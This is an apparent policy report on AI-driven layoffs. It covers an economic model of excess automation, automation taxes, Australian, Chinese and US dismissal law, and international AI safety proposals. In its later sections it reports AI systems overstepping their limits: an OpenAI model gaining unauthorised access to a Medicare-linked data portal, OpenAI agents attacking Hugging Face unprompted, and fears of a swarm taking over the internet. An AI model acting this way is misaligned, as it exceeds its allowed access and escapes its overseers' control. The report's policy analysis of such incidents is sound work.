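Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume a single industry of N identical firms that all choose at the same moment what share of their work to automate. Replacing a worker saves s, the wage w minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and a number k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and the owners spend nothing on them. New jobs or benefits replace a share η of the lost wages. The sales that the industry loses for each automated task are therefore

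ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Each firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss. It automates until the next task would cost as much as it saves, so it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its work. If the firms instead maximized their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and automate a share (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the excess automation. These formulas apply only when both shares fall between 0 and 1.

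For instance, if the wage is 1, the cost of AI 0.3, λ 0.5, η 0.3 and k 1, then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Seven competing firms would each automate 65% of their work, but their joint profit would be highest at 35%. A monopolist would choose 35% because it would bear the whole loss in sales. Competition, which normally protects customers, makes the excess automation larger here.

Concentration gives Australia's banking industry less protection than this reasoning suggests. Its four large banks would each bear a good part of any loss that stayed within the industry, but bank employees are a small fraction of bank customers. When a bank dismisses someone, most of the lost spending would have gone to shops, builders and airlines, so the loss is spread over far more than four firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that a one-industry model understates the problem for this reason.

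The ten-firm example is the special case in which every task is equally easy to automate (k = 0), and it assumes fairly expensive AI. For the layoffs to destroy 30 of sales, the workers must have earned at least 30. Suppose they earned 40, so that the AI costs 30. If the price of AI then fell to 5, each firm would save 35, and all ten firms would gain 5 by automating together. The workers would still lose their wages, but automation would no longer leave the owners worse off. When some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms can still automate too much with cheap AI, but full automation leaves every owner poorer only if the AI saves less than the sales it destroys.

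### Profits, prices and new jobs

Some of the savings from automation return to firms when owners spend their profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this narrows the excess automation but seldom removes it. If the owners in the example spent half of any gain in profit on the ten firms' products, and cut their spending by half of any loss, a firm that automated alone would gain 5 instead of 7, so it would still automate. If all ten automated, each would lose 40 instead of 20, because owners whose profits had fallen would spend less. If AI were priced at 5 and all ten automated, the owners' spending would double each firm's gain from 5 to 10.

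A bigger gap in the model is that money spent on AI never comes back as sales. When AI costs 30, AI suppliers receive most of the 40 that used to go to workers. If the suppliers, their staff and their shareholders spent all of it with the same ten firms, sales would not fall. In reality, much of it pays for chips, electricity and data centres, often in other countries. The model therefore describes a country that imports most of its AI, such as Australia, better than the world as a whole.

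If AI lets firms produce more, prices also fall and the same income buys more goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure leaves out this benefit. However, total spending in their model depends on people's incomes, so firms sell more goods without earning more money. Lower prices also don't reduce what people owe on their mortgages. A worker whose pay falls from $100,000 to $60,000 may find software and legal advice much cheaper, but still owes the bank $500,000.

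The strongest objection is that enough new work would remove the problem. If new jobs restored two thirds of the spending lost in the example, each firm's automation would reduce sales by 10 instead of 30, and the ten firms would break even by automating together. If displaced workers found jobs as good as their old ones, η would be 1 and there would be no externality. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too slowly, because each would receive only part of the benefit from its former workers' higher spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely to happen soon, because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

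They do not claim that anyone is in the trap yet. The sign would be profits falling across an industry that was making mass layoffs, and they suggest looking for it in banks' back offices, where regulators already collect good data. The big four banks did not show this pattern in 2026. ANZ's profit rose after its cuts, and NAB's fell before it had made most of its cuts.

### The case for a tax on automation

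Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies by asking whether each would change a firm's decision to automate. A tax on profits would not, because the firm would still gain by automating. If the government took 30% of every firm's profit, the gain from automating alone would fall from 7 to 4.9. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, would not change the decision either, because it would raise sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automated.

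Retraining and payments for displaced workers would do more, because they replace some of the lost spending. Giving workers a share of profits would also help, but a firm would have no reason to offer it. In a ten-firm industry, each dollar it gave away would bring back at most ten cents in sales. The firms could agree to automate less, but each would gain 7 by breaking the agreement, and its rivals would find it hard to check how much work it had automated.

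Their preferred remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm done to other firms. In the example, the tax would be 27. A firm that automated alone would then lose 20 instead of gaining 7, so none would do it. Any tax above 7 would stop these ten firms, but 27 is the right rate because it allows only automation that saves more than the total sales it destroys. A firm that could save 35 would pay the tax, lose 3 in sales and be 5 better off, which equals its saving minus the 30 in sales lost across all firms. A tax of 8 would leave automation profitable for a firm that saved only 20, even though it destroyed sales worth 30.

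In the fuller model, firms would still automate some tasks and pay the tax on them. The government could spend the money on retraining, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed later.

Automated tasks would be very difficult to measure. NAB attributed 15 of its 2,500 planned cuts to AI, and a tax on each job lost to AI would give every bank a strong reason to report a similarly low figure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and records of AI purchases, and they argue that even a rough tax would do some good. But those records would not show whether a bank had bought AI to replace its analysts or to help them. A tax on both uses would discourage banks from buying AI to help analysts, even though that use might save jobs.

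They found that a basic income fails to make firms automate less, but it could still prevent a slump. If the government gave households enough money to keep up their spending and mortgage payments, layoffs would do much less damage to shops and banks. Matos was worried about a crisis, not about firms automating somewhat more than is efficient, so income support would address more of his concern than the comparison of remedies suggests.

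### When national rules would fail

If all ten firms were in one country and sold only to its residents, the national government could solve the problem alone by imposing the tax of 27. International rules would be needed only if some of the harm or competition crossed the border.

Suppose each of the ten firms is in a different country, with sales still spread evenly across all ten countries. A government that cared only about its own firm's profit would never impose the tax, since holding back always costs that firm 7. But most governments also care about wages. In the model, workers who cut their spending by 30 must have lost at least 30 in income, so a country whose firm held back would give up 7 in profit and keep at least 30 in wages. It could compensate the firm in full and still come out ahead, whatever the other nine countries did.

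The demand externality on its own is therefore a fairly weak argument for global rules. A country acting alone fails mainly when its firms lose business to foreign rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave this effect out of their basic model by assuming that every firm sells the same amount. If the nine firms that automate instead used part of their savings to cut prices, and customers left the tenth, its workers would lose their jobs anyway and the country would also lose the firm's profit. This could easily happen to an Australian software exporter but not to a hairdresser.

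Home lending, like hairdressing, is relatively hard to move abroad. Someone buying a house in Brisbane needs a lender that operates in Australia, so a tax on automation could cover every such lender, including foreign ones. The bank's back office is much easier to move. If Australia taxed automated software testing, a bank could buy the testing from a supplier in India that used AI agents, and the tax office would see only an invoice. ANZ's proposal to outsource its New Zealand testing shows that banks already consider such arrangements for other reasons.

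Investors may prefer to build data centres and start companies in countries that don't tax automation, so a country that taxes it heavily could lose new jobs while protecting existing ones.

A government could respond by charging imports for the automation used to produce them, as some governments do for carbon emissions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest either this or coordination between countries, because a tax in one country could push automation offshore. A border charge would protect firms that sell at home but do little for exporters. Officials would also have to find out how a foreign supplier had done its work, which is harder for a legal document or code than for a tonne of steel.

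Coordination would not have to include every country. In the ten-country example, suppose four countries sign a binding agreement to hold back and the other six automate. Each of the four loses 18 in sales, but each would have ended up 20 worse off if the four had automated too, so the agreement leaves them better off on profits alone. Three countries would not be enough, because each would lose 21 by holding back and 20 if all three automated too. The agreement has to cover more than a third of the market here (the saving of 10 divided by the loss of 30). Its members would still need some protection against being undercut by the other six, and each would still gain 7 by cheating.

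### Importing someone else's crisis

Even perfect rules for Australian employers would not protect Australia from the effects of mass layoffs elsewhere. The RBA says a foreign shock would reach Australia mainly through trade and through Australian banks' access to money from overseas. If American and Chinese households cut their spending, Australian exporters would sell less. If foreign investors grew nervous, Australian banks would pay more to borrow abroad and would charge customers more or lend less. More Australians could then lose their jobs and fall behind on their loans.

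A country in an ordinary recession can often recover partly by selling more to countries that are doing better. It could not do this if most large economies were laying people off at the same time. Each government would also be tempted to spend too little on its own recovery, since some of the money would go on imports and help firms in other countries. This is the ten-firm problem with governments in place of firms, and it supports international cooperation on spending more than it supports common rules on layoffs.

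Australia could partly defend itself by cutting interest rates, because the RBA's rate was 4.6% in late 2026. If lenders passed on a cut of four percentage points, a household with a $500,000 variable-rate loan would save about $20,000 a year in interest. Inflation of 4% was a reason not to cut at that point, but a collapse in spending would probably bring inflation down.

The government could also replace part of the lost wages. Paying $50,000 a year to 700,000 displaced workers, about 5% of those with jobs, would cost $35 billion a year, which is expensive but feasible for a few years. If seven million people, half of those with jobs, were displaced, the same payments would cost $350 billion a year, and the government would also lose the income tax those workers used to pay.

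National policy will probably be enough if AI displaces workers gradually, most of them find new jobs before their savings run out, and the affected industries serve mainly local customers. A crisis becomes likely if employers in many countries lay off experienced workers with mortgages within a year or two and new jobs are slow to appear. Existing stress tests cover milder versions of this scenario, with unemployment of up to about 11%.

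In the extreme case where half of all jobs disappeared, Australia's hardest problem might be raising enough tax revenue. If AI produced what those workers used to, the income would still exist, but much of it would go to AI companies and their shareholders in other countries. Australia could tax the profits those companies earned from Australian customers only if the companies couldn't easily shift the profits to other countries on paper. An agreement on where such profits are taxed might matter more to a country that imports its AI than an agreement on layoffs.

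## National rules on AI and dismissals

A government that wants to limit layoffs caused by AI can require employers to report them, give notice or pay for them, or it can ban them. Australian law, passed long before language models existed, already requires some notice and payment. Chinese arbitrators and judges have come closest to a ban by ruling that an employer cannot dismiss someone merely because AI now does the work. In the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, the newest measures are limited to collecting information.

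### When a redundancy is lawful in Australia

The Fair Work Act 2009 covers most private employers in Australia. Under the Act, an employee cannot win an unfair dismissal case if the redundancy was "genuine", which requires three things. First, the employer must no longer need anyone to do the job because of a change in how it operates. Second, it must have met any duty to consult staff under the award (the minimum conditions for an industry) or the enterprise agreement (the terms negotiated for one employer's staff). Third, it could not reasonably have moved the person to another job in its own business or a related company.

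Replacing someone with AI can easily meet the first condition. A bank that uses a program to check payslips no longer needs a person to do it, and under the Act it doesn't matter whether the bank could have afforded to keep that person. CBA's 45 call-centre redundancies would probably have failed the condition, because customers were still ringing and people still had to answer. An employer that replaces staff before the technology is ready can therefore fail it too, but the law permits the replacement once AI works well.

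The duty to consult also has limits. Under the standard award clause, it begins when an employer has made a definite decision to introduce a major change, such as a change in technology. The employer must then tell the affected staff and their representatives, give them information in writing, discuss how to reduce the harm and consider their replies promptly, but it does not need their agreement. Staff usually hear about the change too late to influence the decision itself, though they can influence how it is carried out.

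Unions complain that even this limited duty often achieves little. Steven McGibbony, a union official at the Bureau of Meteorology, told an earlier parliamentary inquiry into digital workplaces that consultation was "often ineffective and tokenistic", according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*. But an employer that treats consultation as a formality takes a legal risk. A worker on $155,000 a year won an unfair dismissal case over AI after the company had already decided to dismiss him, according to Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026). An employer may choose the technology before it consults, but consultation has little purpose if the employer has also chosen whom to dismiss.

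If Australia's Fair Work Commission finds a dismissal unfair, it can order the employer to take the worker back or to pay compensation of up to 26 weeks' pay.

The employer's duty to look for another job for the worker may protect people better. In August 2025 the High Court, Australia's highest court, ruled on a mine that had dismissed employees while keeping contractors. It held in *Helensburgh Coal v Bartley* that the commission could ask whether the mine should reasonably have given some of the contractors' work to its own employees. A bank that replaces its testers with AI agents and hires an outside firm to run them might now have to explain why it could not train the testers to do that work. The bank could probably justify its decision if the work needs skills that would take years to learn.

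Redundancy pay compensates people but does little to discourage layoffs. The legal minimum rises from four weeks' pay after one year of service to 16 weeks after nine, then drops to 12 weeks after ten. Employers with fewer than 15 staff are generally exempt. Someone earning $120,000 a year with nine years' service would get about $37,000. If an AI system did the same work for $60,000 a year less, the employer would recover the payment in a little over seven months. Large banks usually pay more than the minimum. ANZ's restructuring charge came to as much as $160,000 per employee, which would take two years and eight months to recover at the same saving.

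An employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or structural reasons must also notify Services Australia, the federal welfare agency. The notice must give the reasons, the number and kinds of employees affected, and the timing. The Act does not require the government to publish these reasons or require employers to identify cuts due to AI. An employer could avoid giving notice by making separate decisions to dismiss groups of fewer than 15.

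These protections apply only to dismissals. A bank that leaves a job empty after someone resigns does not have to show that the job was redundant, provide redundancy pay or notify Services Australia.

### What unions want employers to do

In July 2025 the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), to which most Australian unions belong, proposed mandatory consultation with staff before an employer brings in AI. It also proposed "enforceable" AI implementation agreements, which would cover job security, retraining, data collection and openness about how the technology works. iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs* reported that the ACTU wanted a national AI act and a new authority to back these agreements.

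An agreement of this kind could do much more than the present duty to consult. For example, a bank that wanted AI agents to check home-loan documents might have to promise to retrain anyone whose work the agents took over, and to make no forced redundancies among its loan staff for two years. The bank could still shrink the team by not replacing people who left, unless the agreement also covered vacancies.

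A rule that applies before an employer introduces AI would also have to define what counts as introducing it. Many banks already give staff an AI assistant, and the supplier regularly improves the model behind it. An assistant that could only summarise documents might be able to process whole applications after an upgrade. The bank could then automate much more work without opening new talks if the rule did not treat the upgrade as a new technology, but treating every upgrade as one might mean the talks never end.

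The ACTU renewed the argument before the Joint AI committee in November 2026. Melissa Donnelly, the ACTU's secretary, argued that current workplace law leaves employees too exposed to losing their jobs, to intrusive monitoring and to employers who train AI on their work without properly asking them (Sugue, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*, 2026). The Australian Services Union made a narrower request, asking employers to be more open about the changes they expected AI to bring (McNamara, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*, 2026). This would give staff more time to look for other work or retrain, even if it saved no jobs.

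The earlier inquiry, by a House of Representatives committee, had also recommended changes to the Fair Work Act. Its proposals included a review to ensure that the Act covered employment decisions made with AI and that employers were liable for them, according to OHS Reps' *AI AND THE FUTURE OF WORK*. That would help a worker selected for dismissal by a program that scored their performance unfairly, but it would do little for one whose manager dismissed them because a program could do their job, since a person made that decision.

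Business groups strongly opposed the House committee's package, warning that some of the changes would increase "union power by stifling innovation", according to InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules*. The concern is fair for agreements that a union could refuse to sign, because staff might then block a tool that helped customers and threatened nobody's job. It is a weak objection to earlier consultation, which leaves the final decision with the employer. Earlier consultation might also have prevented CBA's mistake, since the call-centre staff already knew that calls were rising.

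### The proposal to license AI models

The union movement has a separate proposal on AI model safety. In September 2026, a few days after Musk, Amodei and Altman warned about the pace of AI development, *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (Donnelly, 2026) called for developers to be licensed before they can sell AI models in Australia. Licensed companies would have to undergo regular safety audits, build safeguards against high-risk uses and report major incidents. Those that broke the rules would face stiff penalties, and the government could ultimately ban their models from the Australian market.

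Donnelly wanted the Australian AI Safety Institute to run the scheme. The government had set up the institute early in 2026 to test advanced AI and advise on its risks. In *AI Plan puts workers at the centre*, the ACTU had initially welcomed it as a body that would help ensure that AI complied with Australian law. Licensing companies is a different job from testing and advising, and Donnelly acknowledged that the institute would need greater powers.

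A licence of this kind would not directly prevent layoffs, because it would not restrict staffing. If an AI model passed its audit, resisted misuse and stayed within the systems it was allowed to use, a bank could buy it and, without breaking the licensing rules, dismiss everyone whose work the model could do.

There could still be indirect effects. An audit might make employers wait a few more months for a new model. The threat of a market ban might also make a careful bank keep more staff, because it would struggle to process loans if it had replaced its loan checkers with a model that the regulator then withdrew. Arranging to switch to a second licensed model would be a cheaper way to reduce this risk than keeping some experienced people.

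The union proposal covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Donnelly asked for "proactive risk mitigation requirements for developers and deployers", and a bank that uses AI is a deployer. If parliament counted mass redundancy as a risk, a licence could require a bank to plan for the people it displaced. But the duties Donnelly listed are about safety, security and misuse, and the ACTU's proposals on job security are in its plan for workplace agreements.

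### The government's planned regulator

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI regulator on 10 November 2026, two days before Matos spoke to the economics committee. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies with the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties. White wrote in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to assess risks and publish information about their safety frameworks.

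Albanese was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. He accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the arrangements for such breaches, including that the government consider criminal penalties for companies that flagrantly disregard their obligations.

The planned duties closely resemble the audits, incident reports and penalties in the union proposal. The main difference is that the announced plan does not require a licence, so a developer could presumably sell a model without first getting approval. The ACTU still welcomed the plan in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*.

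The regulator would partly address Matos's concern about attacks on banks, because evaluators could look for dangerous hacking abilities, but its announced powers do not cover layoffs.

### What the Joint AI committee recommended

Both houses of parliament set up the Joint AI committee on 20 August 2026, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues noted in *From patchwork to playbook* (2026). The committee published its final report about three months later, with more than 40 recommendations. It heard that staff often felt management had imposed AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation before a workplace starts using AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

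Encouragement might persuade an employer that had not thought of consulting its staff, but an employer that wanted to avoid consultation could ignore it. The ACTU had asked for a duty that it could enforce. Under Recommendation 44, the government would also work with unions and industry so that both businesses and workers benefit when AI raises productivity, especially in small and medium-sized firms. Workers might benefit through higher pay or shorter hours, but the recommendation does not entitle them to either.

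The committee also proposed a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, and supported the AI safety regulator that Albanese had already announced. A permanent committee could ask the banks every year how many jobs they had automated or left unfilled. That would give Australia information it now lacks, provided the members pressed for precise answers.

Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* considered the report's recommendations a solid start, provided the government acted on them. They had little reason to object to the recommendations on work, which would not require employers to keep any staff.

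David Pocock, an independent senator, argued in a 69-page dissenting report that the majority was silent or too weak on several of the public's main concerns, and that "Australians are already losing their jobs to AI", according to CPA's *Pocock*. His main reported proposals are about data centres and copyright rather than dismissals. They include a 5% levy on data-centre revenue and a pause on approving new data centres until stricter rules are in place.

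The levy would raise money the government could spend on displaced workers, but it would hardly change an employer's decision. Suppose AI cost a firm $30,000 a year and replaced a worker paid $40,000. Even if the whole cost were data-centre charges and the supplier passed on the full levy, the price would rise only to $31,500, and the firm would still save $8,500. The firm could also buy AI that ran in another country's data centres.

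Pocock had earlier questioned the committee's independence. In October the committee sent the prime minister more than six pages of early advice, mainly on copyright, infrastructure and the security of government systems. Pocock said the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw a copy on which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and her Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, said the committee was working independently. The marked-up copy shows that the government commented on the letter, but not that it weakened the final report's recommendations on work.

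None of the committee's recommendations has become law, and the government may take a long time to answer them. The Australian Government (2026) responded on 1 April 2026 to a Senate report on AI from November 2024, more than 16 months later. Its response to the House inquiry on workplaces, coordinated by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, took about a year and promised to share the benefits of AI while managing its risks. Ministers moved much faster on the Medicare breach, so they can act quickly when an incident embarrasses the government, but gradual job losses may not create the same pressure.

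### Business objections to Australian rules

Google and Microsoft told the Joint AI committee that excessive regulation could make Australia less attractive to investors and reduce its productivity gains. Google argued that existing laws already covered AI and that regulators should deal with it sector by sector. It warned that separate Australian rules could isolate local companies from international standards, raise the cost of exporting and delay access to new technology, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Andrew McKellar, who heads the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, accepted that the government should set standards but wanted them to follow an international approach.

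These objections are strongest for rules on AI models. A developer sells much the same model everywhere, and Australia is a small market. If Australia demanded tests that no other country required, a company might well delay releasing its model there. Donnelly disagreed, arguing that democracies could cooperate on regulation only if one of them moved first, and that Australia should. Not all AI companies share Google's view. Anthropic asked governments, including Australia's, to impose safety obligations on developers.

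The argument for uniform standards is much weaker for rules on dismissals. Countries already have very different laws on notice and redundancy pay, and multinational employers manage to follow them. An Australian bank could use the same AI model as an American bank while giving its staff longer notice. The employer would pay for the longer notice, not the AI developer, although it could reduce the cost by outsourcing the work.

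### Chinese rulings against replacing people with AI

In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a ruling about a worker surnamed Liu, who had collected map data for a technology company since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to collecting the data automatically with AI, closed Liu's department and later ended Liu's contract. An arbitration commission ruled the dismissal unlawful.

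The company had relied on a provision of China's Labour Contract Law that allows dismissal after a "major change in the objective circumstances" on which a contract was based. The change must make the contract impossible to carry out, and the employer must first have tried and failed to agree on new terms with the worker. The provision is meant for events largely outside the employer's control, such as a forced relocation. The arbitrators decided that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not pass the risk of that choice on to Liu.

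The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court applied similar reasoning in a case it publicised in April 2026. A worker surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the quality of an AI system's answers. When the company decided that AI could do this work, it offered Zhou another position at 15,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut. Zhou refused and the company ended the contract. The court found that the company had not shown that the contract had become impossible to carry out, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

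Under Australian law, an employer that no longer needs a person to collect map data can usually make that person redundant, even though it chose to buy the AI that replaced them. Under the Chinese rulings, that choice counts against the dismissal.

However, the rulings do not guarantee anyone a job. Ordinary severance is roughly one month's pay for each year of service, and a worker dismissed illegally can either ask to return or take double that amount. Someone who has worked ten years and earns 20,000 yuan a month would normally receive 400,000 yuan instead of 200,000. If AI did the job almost for free, the company would recover the extra 200,000 yuan in ten months of saved wages. Some employers might accept this cost, so in practice the rule can do more to compensate workers than to protect their jobs.

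A larger limit is the same law's separate provision for mass layoffs of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce. The permitted reasons include "major technological innovation", if the employer still needs to cut staff after changing their contracts. The employer must explain the plan to the union or all staff 30 days in advance, consider their views and report the plan to the labour authorities. It must also give some workers priority to stay, including those who are their family's only earner. A company that could not lawfully dismiss one map surveyor because of AI might therefore be able to dismiss 200 people for much the same reason, if it followed the procedure and the authorities accepted AI as a major technological innovation.

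Employers can also get around the rulings if they pay people to resign, let some fixed-term contracts expire or stop hiring. The rulings offer the strongest protection to employees on long-running contracts and hardly any to graduates looking for a first job. Earlier decisions do not bind Chinese courts in the way they bind Australian ones. The authorities publish selected cases to guide other judges and arbitrators, but a court could reach a different result if, for example, the employer had offered a similar job at the same pay.

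### New York's question and the federal reporting bill

American law gives workers much less protection against dismissal. Under the federal WARN Act of 1988, most employers with at least 100 staff must give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. New York State requires 90 days and covers smaller employers. Neither law requires employers to have a good reason for the layoffs. An employer can often avoid giving notice by cutting fewer people at each site, although the federal law counts some rounds of layoffs together if they fall within a 90-day period.

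In March 2025 New York began asking employers on its layoff notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoff. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology, such as AI or robots. In almost a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which were both investing heavily in AI.

Goldman's count attributes 0.3% of American layoffs to AI. At that rate, about half a notice among New York's 160 would be expected to cite AI, so finding none would be unsurprising. At the 40% in the Challenger count for May 2026, the expected number would be 64. The New York result is consistent with AI playing almost no part, but also with employers preferring not to mention it on an official form, since they can describe the change as a restructuring.

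The form also doesn't count jobs that disappear without a layoff. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would go further, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Listed companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, had hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the results.

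The count of unfilled vacancies is the most useful part, because the Stanford payroll study found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI lost out because employers hired less. If Australia had a similar law, ANZ would have to report a junior analyst's job that it left empty because the rest of the team now used AI. It would not have to report its supplier's use of AI to test software, and a private supplier might not have to either.

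The bill has the same weakness as the New York form, because employers would decide for themselves whether a job cut was substantially due to AI. Still, asking every company the same question each quarter would make it easier to spot a sudden change. The bill would not delay layoffs, forbid them or compensate anyone. It went to a Senate committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

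### Dimon on phasing in mass layoffs

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan, has been more open to direct limits on layoffs than most business leaders. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he would agree to let governments stop companies from replacing large numbers of workers with AI if this were necessary to "save society". For example, he expected civil unrest if self-driving trucks displaced two million American drivers at once and their next jobs paid far less. He wanted companies to phase in the change instead.

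Dimon's remark, like Matos's, was conditional. He did not call for an immediate ban, and he expected AI to bring large benefits, including new medical treatments. But his remedy was more specific than Matos's. A government would phase in layoffs, delaying them without trying to keep every job permanently, and one country could do this alone.

Delaying dismissals can make a large difference. Dismissing two million truck drivers in one month would more than double the usual monthly number of American layoffs. Spread evenly over ten years, the same job losses would add about 16,700 layoffs a month, an increase of roughly 1%. Many older drivers would retire in that time, and fewer young people would train for a disappearing job.

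A limit on layoffs would be hard to apply to companies that start with few employees. If a trucking firm had to keep most of its drivers for ten years, a new company running only self-driving trucks could charge less and take the older firm's customers without dismissing anyone. If the older firm then went bankrupt, its drivers would lose their jobs anyway. To prevent this, a government would have to limit how quickly anyone could put driverless trucks on the road, which it can do within its own borders.

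## Proposals for international rules on AI

A government can slow layoffs within its own borders, but Matos wanted governments to act together. By late November 2026 there were three prominent proposals for international cooperation on AI. All three concern the safety of AI models, and none would restrict layoffs.

| | Calls for a slowdown | Paris Call | UN framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
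| Parties | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX | Six governments and ten companies at first, more later | All UN members, if they agree |
| Main duties | Admit outside evaluators; limit the pace of development | Test models, disclose risks, report incidents | Common tests, safeguards and transparency |
| Enforcement | Voluntary until governments legislate | National authorities | Independent oversight, not yet designed |
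| Employment | Economic disruption listed as a risk | Nothing on layoffs | Nothing on layoffs |

### The September calls to slow development

Dario Amodei of Anthropic began the September calls with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed it the same day, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

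Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

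In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but the rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objected to an AI company deciding how fast the industry should go. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A common speed limit could help the leader stay ahead, but support for slowing down went well beyond Anthropic. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to prepare for an internationally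 coordinated slowdown in automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, as Sloan noted in *Pacing consensus* (2026). Karpf's objection is a better argument for having legislators set the limit than for having no limit.

Slower AI progress could help workers indirectly by giving them more time. Suppose AI would otherwise lead employers to lay off half the workforce over three years, on top of the usual 1% a month, and a slowdown stretched this to five years. If a fifth of unemployed people found work each month, unemployment would settle at 8.4% instead of 10.7%.

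However, employers are still learning to use the models they already have. If a bank needs three years to reorganise its work around a model it bought in 2026, a slowdown in AI development in 2027 will do little to delay its next few rounds of job cuts. The slowdown would matter more to workers whose jobs are safe only because current models make too many mistakes.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first governments to sign. The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone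 and the United Kingdom. Australia is on neither list. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the meeting, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Developers that signed promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to keep the ability to shut down models under their control. They would support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and everyone promised to share information about serious incidents.

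The declaration requires signatories to comply strictly with safety standards, but national authorities decide which standards apply, so developers in a country without any would have nothing to comply with. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents that cross borders.

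Macron later suggested much stronger enforcement, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Google could more easily ignore a declaration than the loss of customers in 18 countries. But governments would have to put the condition into law, and their own businesses would suffer if a major supplier refused it.

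The Paris text promises to clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including harm across borders, but goes no further towards compensating people. That might help a hospital whose records an AI agent had erased, but it would not help a bank employee who was lawfully made redundant. The agreement is more useful against the cyber-attacks that Matos fears, since an early alert about a dangerous model could give ANZ time to protect its systems.

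### Guterres's one-year deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that could not afford to carry out the rules themselves. Guterres made the proposal in Bridgetown at the end of an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted.

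The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable in the way that makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In aviation, a UN agency sets the standards but cannot ground a plane. The standards have force largely because each country can refuse to let an unsafe foreign airline land. Governments could similarly bar AI models that fail an agreed test, which is close to what Macron suggested.

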